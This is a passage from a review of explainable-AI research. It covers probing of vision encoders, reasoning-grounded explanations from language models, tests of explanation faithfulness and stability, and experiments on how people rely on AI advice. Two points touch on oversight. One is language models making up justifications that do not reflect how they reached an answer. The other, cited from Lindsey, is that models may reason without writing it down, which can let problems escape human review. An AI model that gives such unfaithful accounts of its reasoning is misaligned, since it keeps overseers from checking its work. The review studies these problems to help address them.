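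They selected 16,288 photographs that each contained a main object and a secondary one, such as a cat or dog with a chair, bench, couch or bed. They balanced the combinations so that knowing the animal, for instance, did not help predict the furniture. They then trained probes on nine encoders, using simple linear classifiers to predict an object from the tokens.

With BLIP, a model trained to write captions, the CLS token identified the main object 91% of the time, about as often as the average of the object's own tokens (92%). For the secondary object, the rates were 66% for the CLS token and 81% for the object's own tokens. A program that relies on the CLS token's summary of the image can therefore miss background objects that the encoder has represented in other tokens. The larger version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was an exception because its CLS token did better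 than the object tokens.

The objects' representations were not fully separate either. The main object could be identified from tokens covering the secondary one with 89% accuracy, and the secondary object from the main one's tokens with 65%. Some mixing may be useful, since a couch can help identify a blurred cat, but it could also mislead the model when a familiar object appears in an unusual place.

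Training affected the object's own tokens as well as the summary (CLS) token. When BLIP's caption left out a secondary object, accuracy fell by 17 points with both, from 96% to 79% with the CLS token and from 99% to 82% with the object's own tokens. Accuracy was often highest before the last layer. In the larger BLIP, accuracy on secondary objects fell from 87% in layer 20 to 73% in layer 23. Khajuria and colleagues propose choosing a layer by how well an object's tokens identify secondary objects. In a separate test with 20 other kinds of object, this method picked the best layer for four of the nine encoders and came within one layer for another four.

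Khajuria and colleagues acknowledge that probes have limits. A probe may tell cats from dogs by a single feature. If a probe fails to find information, the information may still be there, since a more complex classifier might find it. And as with concept directions, finding information doesn't show that the network uses it.

The paper appears under "XAI for scientific discovery" in *3rd xAI 2025*, dblp's contents list for the second volume. It could also have gone under representational alignment, the study of how closely a system's internal representations match those of people or other systems, because it uses the human ability to attend to one object at a time as its standard. The third volume's section on representational alignment covers varied topics, including XpertAI, shortcuts that networks learn, and how to remove traces of eye movement from brain recordings.

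### Language models as subjects and as writers

Some of the Istanbul papers try to explain language models. *Leaking LoRA*, in the first volume, deals with how these models store knowledge and leak passwords. Other papers use language models to write explanations of different systems. In the third volume, *Explainable Optimization* uses them to make optimisation results easier to understand, and *GraphXAIN* presents explanations of graph neural networks as narratives.

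Most people find a paragraph easier to read than a table of scores, but a fluent explanation may not be faithful to the model it describes. Language models learn to produce likely text, so they may generate a common reason for refusing a loan, such as a short employment history, even if the lender's model didn't use it. The reader can't detect this error from the wording. Giving the language model feature scores helps only if the scores are faithful and the text matches them.

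Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, study how a language model can explain its own answers. A model that answers first and explains afterwards tends to make up a justification, so they train it to write a short reasoning sequence first. The program then sends a command to answer or to explain, and the model produces each text from the reasoning without access to the other.

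In one task, the model decides on mortgages by following fictional rules. For one applicant, its reasoning was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits are the results of four comparisons, and the last means that the lender grants the mortgage. The explanation states the comparisons in sentences, such as that the applicant's income is below $110,000.

Cahlik and colleagues trained five language models, including Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, on 2,000 cases per task and tested them on 200. Besides the mortgages, the tasks included a randomly generated decision tree with seven levels of questions. They counted an explanation as correct if it ended with the right decision. The ranges cover the five models:

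| Task | Correct answers | Correct explanations | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, no reasoning | 45–52% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Decision tree, with reasoning | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgages, no reasoning | 81–86.5% | 93.5–99% | 82–87.5% |
| Mortgages, with reasoning | 97–100% | 97–100% | 100% |

Without reasoning, the models explained the decision tree almost perfectly, but their answers were no better than chance, so the explanations could not have described how the models reached those answers.

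With reasoning, the explanations of the tree became less accurate because they repeated the mistakes in the reasoning. Llama 3 8B got 99.5% of the first decisions right but only 74.5% of the seventh. These explanations are more useful for checking the model, since they now contain the mistake behind a wrong answer. Because the reasoning and the explanation could agree by chance, Cahlik and colleagues also reversed decisions in Llama 3 8B's reasoning, and almost all the changes carried over into both the answer and the explanation.

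The method makes an explanation faithful to the reasoning sequence, but it doesn't explain how the network produced that sequence. The tasks were also unusually easy to check, with a known rule and a reference explanation for every training case. Cahlik and colleagues leave open-ended questions from ordinary users, which have neither, to future work.

### Mechanistic work

The first three volumes, which contain 59 of the 96 papers, include little mechanistic interpretability. None of the 59 titles includes the word "mechanistic" or "circuit", the field's term for a group of components that perform a task together. The closest papers are probably *Leaking LoRA*, on a method for assessing which filters matter in an image network, and *From Colors to Classes* (2025), on how concepts emerge in vision transformers. Erogullari and colleagues and Khajuria and colleagues also work with activations,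 but they locate information without tracing which components compute it.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has since moved from trying to understand networks completely towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

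## Papers on testing explanations and on how people use them

An explanation of why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog" is much harder to check than the label itself, because researchers don't know what happened inside the network. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures that researchers compute instead. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

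People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Suppose a heatmap for the dog photograph highlights the grass. The network may rely on the grass, in which case the heatmap is faithful and has revealed a flaw in the network. Or the network may rely on the dog, in which case the explanation method has failed. A poor method might also highlight the dog when the network relies on the grass, and someone who judged the heatmap by its appearance would then trust a flawed network.

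To test explanations, researchers remove features and compute how the prediction changes, create tasks in which they know what the correct answer depends on, or run experiments with people. The results can conflict, because people may dislike a faithful explanation, and an explanation they like may not improve their decisions. Dembinsky and colleagues write that people do not necessarily find more faithful explanations more plausible. They also cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully.

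### Removing features

In a deletion test, a program removes features in the order of their scores and records the model's confidence. If the scores are faithful, the confidence should fall quickly. Take a lender's model that is 90% confident in refusing an applicant. An explanation method ranks employment history first, followed by debts, income and postcode. The program replaces each in turn with the average among all applicants, then does the same in random orders for comparison. These are invented results for a model in which each feature has a fixed effect, whatever the values of the others:

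| Features removed | Confidence, order of scores | Confidence, average of random orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 55% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 35% | 55% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% |
| All 4 | 20% | 20% |

Averaged over the first three removals, the model's confidence is about 52 percentage points below its starting value when the program removes features in the order given by the scores, and 35 points below when it removes them in random order. The 17-point difference is evidence that the scores identify features the model relies on. The 52-point drop alone would be weak evidence, since removing almost anything from an input may lower a model's confidence.

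Some tests do the reverse and keep only the highest-ranked features. This helps when two features carry the same information, such as monthly and yearly income. Deleting one of them may change nothing because the model still has the other, but keeping only one shows how well the model performs with it alone.

Other measures use the size of the scores as well as their order. A program changes features and calculates how closely the changes in the prediction match the scores. In the example, scores of 35, 20, 10 and 5 would match perfectly. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, describes several versions in an online guide. Some add random noise to all features, while others set features to zero one at a time or in small groups.

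All these tests depend on what the program puts in place of a removed feature. Suppose that method A ranks employment history first, as above, and method B ranks debts first. The table shows the model's confidence after the program removes only the top feature, again with invented numbers:

| Feature removed | Replaced with the average | Replaced with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Employment history (method A) | 55% | 92% |
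| Debts (method B) | 70% | 40% |

Method A scores better when feature values are replaced with averages, and method B scores better when they are replaced with zeros, even though the model and both explanations stay the same. Having no debts is a good reason to approve a loan, so setting debts to zero sharply lowers the model's confidence in a refusal. Setting years of employment to zero raises that confidence, because zero years is even worse than the applicant's short history.

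*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports related problems in experiments with five attribution methods and four datasets of measurements over time. A way of replacing values could work much better for one class than for another, and the ways that worked best overall often had the largest differences between classes. The best way also depended on the dataset and the type of network. One possible reason for the differences between classes is that the replacement value resembles one of them. If a flat line is typical of healthy patients, for example, flattening parts of a healthy patient's record may hardly change the prediction, even if the attribution scores are good. The paper suggests testing each example with several kinds of replacement that push the prediction towards different classes.

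Knoll, Ullrich and colleagues presented *XAIEV*, a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers. It is one of five papers in the third volume's section on benchmarking and evaluation measures. The framework either removes the parts of an image that an explanation method ranks highest or keeps only those parts, then measures how the classifier's accuracy changes. From these changes it calculates a score for the method, the Accuracy-Sensitivity Quotient.

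Knoll and colleagues compared four explanation methods (Grad-CAM, XRAI, LIME and PRISM) on four types of network (a simple one of their own, VGG, ResNet and ConvNeXt). How well a method did depended strongly on the network, so developers have to repeat the test on their own network instead of relying on results from someone else's. XAIEV measures faithfulness, so people might still find a high-scoring method's heatmaps confusing or useless for their decisions.

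### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers who create their own data know which features matter. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses artificial time series in which certain points distinguish the classes. The researchers compare each explanation with those points and also run a removal test to see whether the two tests agree. In the Istanbul collection of late-breaking work, demos and doctoral proposals, Moustafa (2025) proposes standard artificial datasets for testing explanations this way, and a score for properties such as an explanation's simplicity and completeness.

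However, the known answer describes the data, and the model may have found another way to make correct predictions. Suppose a researcher generates loan records in which only income determines who repays, but people with similar incomes tend to share a postcode. One model might use income and another might use postcode, with equal accuracy. A faithful explanation of the postcode model would highlight postcode, but the benchmark would count it as a mistake.

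Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object to such benchmarks because they can hide differences in how models behave. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well. Explanations can help someone choose among them, but only if the explanations differ when the models do. Comparing every explanation with one ideal answer favours explanations that all look the same. Rawal and colleagues had earlier proposed AXE, a method that evaluates feature scores without an ideal answer.

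A known answer can also make an unfaithful explanation look good. For example, Cahlik and colleagues' language models wrote near-perfect explanations without reasoning first. Artificial tasks provide better evidence when only the intended features contain information about the answer, because a model that predicts well must then be using them.

### Explanations under noise

An explanation that changes completely after a negligible change to the input is hard to trust, even if people like it. Two of the other papers in the benchmarking section (Vascotto and colleagues; Bogaert and colleagues) deal with robustness and stability. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025), in the fifth volume's section on uncertainty, examines how uncertainty about the input or the model carries over into the explanation. It cites earlier work in which researchers added a constant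 to the input and many heatmap methods then gave wrong scores, although the model's output stayed the same.

Measurements contain errors, and a network trained on different data would have slightly different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chiaburu and colleagues imitate both by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the input or to the weights. They then estimate the resulting variation in two ways. The empirical estimate comes from explaining many noisy copies and calculating how much the explanations vary. The analytical estimate needs no noisy copies. It uses a matrix J, which contains the rate at which each score in the explanation changes with each input value or weight. If the scores change in a straight line, their covariance matrix is

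$$\Sigma_e\approx\sigma^2 JJ^{\top}$$

The researchers summarise this matrix in one number, the mean uncertainty in the explanation:

$$\text{MUE}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_e)}{m\,\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

Here e is the original explanation, m is the number of scores in it, and Tr(Σₑ) is the sum of their variances. In the analytical estimate, reducing the noise to a tenth of its size reduces the uncertainty to a hundredth.

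They tested five attribution methods on two small networks, one that recognises handwritten digits and one that predicts the fuel economy of cars. The noise ranged from σ = 0.000001 to σ = 0.5, and they averaged the results over ten examples from each dataset. One method, Occlusion, covers parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes. The other four use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. With noise in the input, the results were:

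| Result | Methods and tasks |
|---|---|
| The two estimates agree, and uncertainty grows with the noise | Occlusion on both tasks; Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on cars |
| Both estimates are zero or close to it when the noise is small | Saliency and Guided Backpropagation on cars |
| The explanations keep varying by the same amount, however small the noise | All four gradient methods on digits |

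The likely cause of the last two results is ReLU, a function inside both networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It divides a network's possible inputs into regions within which the gradient is constant, so small amounts of noise within a region don't affect an explanation that consists only of gradients. The gradient jumps where two regions meet, which probably explains why tiny amounts of noise could change the digit explanations so much. When Chiaburu and colleagues removed ReLU from the digit network, the variation no longer stayed high at low noise. LIME and KernelSHAP also keep varying at low noise, but the researchers attribute this to the methods' random sampling.

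When the noise was in the weights, the two estimates agreed for every method on both tasks. However, the researchers added noise only to the last layer's weights, which affect the output in a particularly simple way, so the estimates may not agree for noise in other layers. They also used only normally distributed noise, while real errors can be skewed or depend on the input.

The analytical estimate does not always take less computation. For one digit image, J has about 1.8 million entries, but once a program has calculated them, it can estimate the uncertainty for any amount of noise. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates before showing users how uncertain an explanation is. If the estimates differ greatly, the method may be unreliable at that level of noise.

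The study measures stability, which is different from faithfulness. A method that produced the same heatmap for every image would have zero uncertainty but explain nothing. The study also didn't involve users, so it doesn't show whether people would understand a warning that an explanation is uncertain or make better decisions because of it.

### Experiments with people

Olesja Lammert of Paderborn University studied how explanations affect angry people, reasoning that anger is common when people use technology and can impair their decisions. Her paper, *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (Lammert, 2025), is in the fifth volume's section on hybrid decision making, according to dblp. It reports an online experiment with participants recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. They chose between lotteries with different risks, and a decision-support system gave them advice.

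Lammert randomly assigned the participants to six groups. Two groups received advice with a "cognitive" explanation, which lists the three features that contributed most to the advice. Two received an "emotional" explanation, which lists no features and encourages people to reconsider because their feelings may have influenced their choice. The other two received advice without an explanation. One group in each pair also received a nudge, an instruction to stay neutral and approach the task objectively and analytically. Lammert gave this instruction first, then made all the participants angry and had them make their decisions.

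She measured reliance by the weight of advice, which researchers usually calculate as

$$\text{WOA}=\frac{\text{final choice}-\text{first choice}}{\text{advice}-\text{first choice}}$$

Someone who first chooses 40, is advised to choose 60 and settles on 50 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Angry participants relied more on the advice when they received either explanation. The nudge also increased reliance, and combining it with an explanation appeared to have a larger effect than an explanation alone. Lammert's research centre, TRR 318 (2025), quotes her conclusion that such a nudge can make people more open to AI recommendations. Part of the effect might arise simply because people who have just received an instruction from the experimenter may be more willing to follow the next piece of advice.

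Lammert measured trust separately and checked whether it was related to reliance, but the overview of findings in her dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI* (2025), covers only the effects on reliance. An earlier lottery experiment gives good reason not to assume that trust rose as well. In it, she and her colleagues compared four kinds of explanation with none among 742 participants. People were more likely to rely on the advice when an explanation listed the top three features behind it than when there was no explanation. Listing every feature that contributed to the advice led to less reliance than listing the top three. Although the three-feature explanation increased reliance, people who followed the advice without an explanation reported more trust than those in three of the four explanation groups, including the three-feature group.

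The effect of an explanation also depends on the person's mood. At the Valletta conference in 2024, Thommes, Lammert and colleagues reported that emotionally aroused participants relied more on advice with a cognitive or emotional explanation than on advice with none. Calmer participants relied more on advice with no explanation than on advice with the cognitive one. The results for angry people may therefore not apply to the same people when they are calm.

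Greater reliance is an improvement only if the advice is good. In another of Lammert's joint studies, people relied more on an AI system when it took longer to answer, although a delay doesn't make an answer more accurate. The emotional explanation in the Istanbul study increased reliance without giving information about how the system had reached its recommendation. The choice of lottery also depends on how much risk a person wants to take, so a choice closer to the advice isn't necessarily a better one.

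A test of whether explanations improve decisions needs tasks with correct answers and some wrong advice. Imagine 100 yes-or-no decisions in which the system is right 80 times. These invented results show how reliance could rise while decisions get worse:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People follow correct advice | 70 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| People follow wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
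| Total times they follow advice | 78 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 77 |

In this example, the explanations lead people to accept five more pieces of correct advice but also ten more pieces of wrong advice. Researchers who measured only how often people accepted the advice would consider the explanations a success.

Other papers in the fifth volume discuss the risk of too much trust or reliance. Brdnik, Colakovic and Karakatic put their conclusion in the title, *Non-experts' Trust in XAI is Unreasonably High*. Kuhl and Bush's *When Bias Backfires* examines whether people adopt an algorithm's bias in their own decisions, and how counterfactual explanations influence this. These explanations describe a change to the input that would have led to a different result, such as two more years of employment for the loan applicant. Lammert also warns against encouraging uncritical acceptance. She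 notes that clinical staff under time pressure may follow a system they don't fully trust, which can lead to misdiagnoses.
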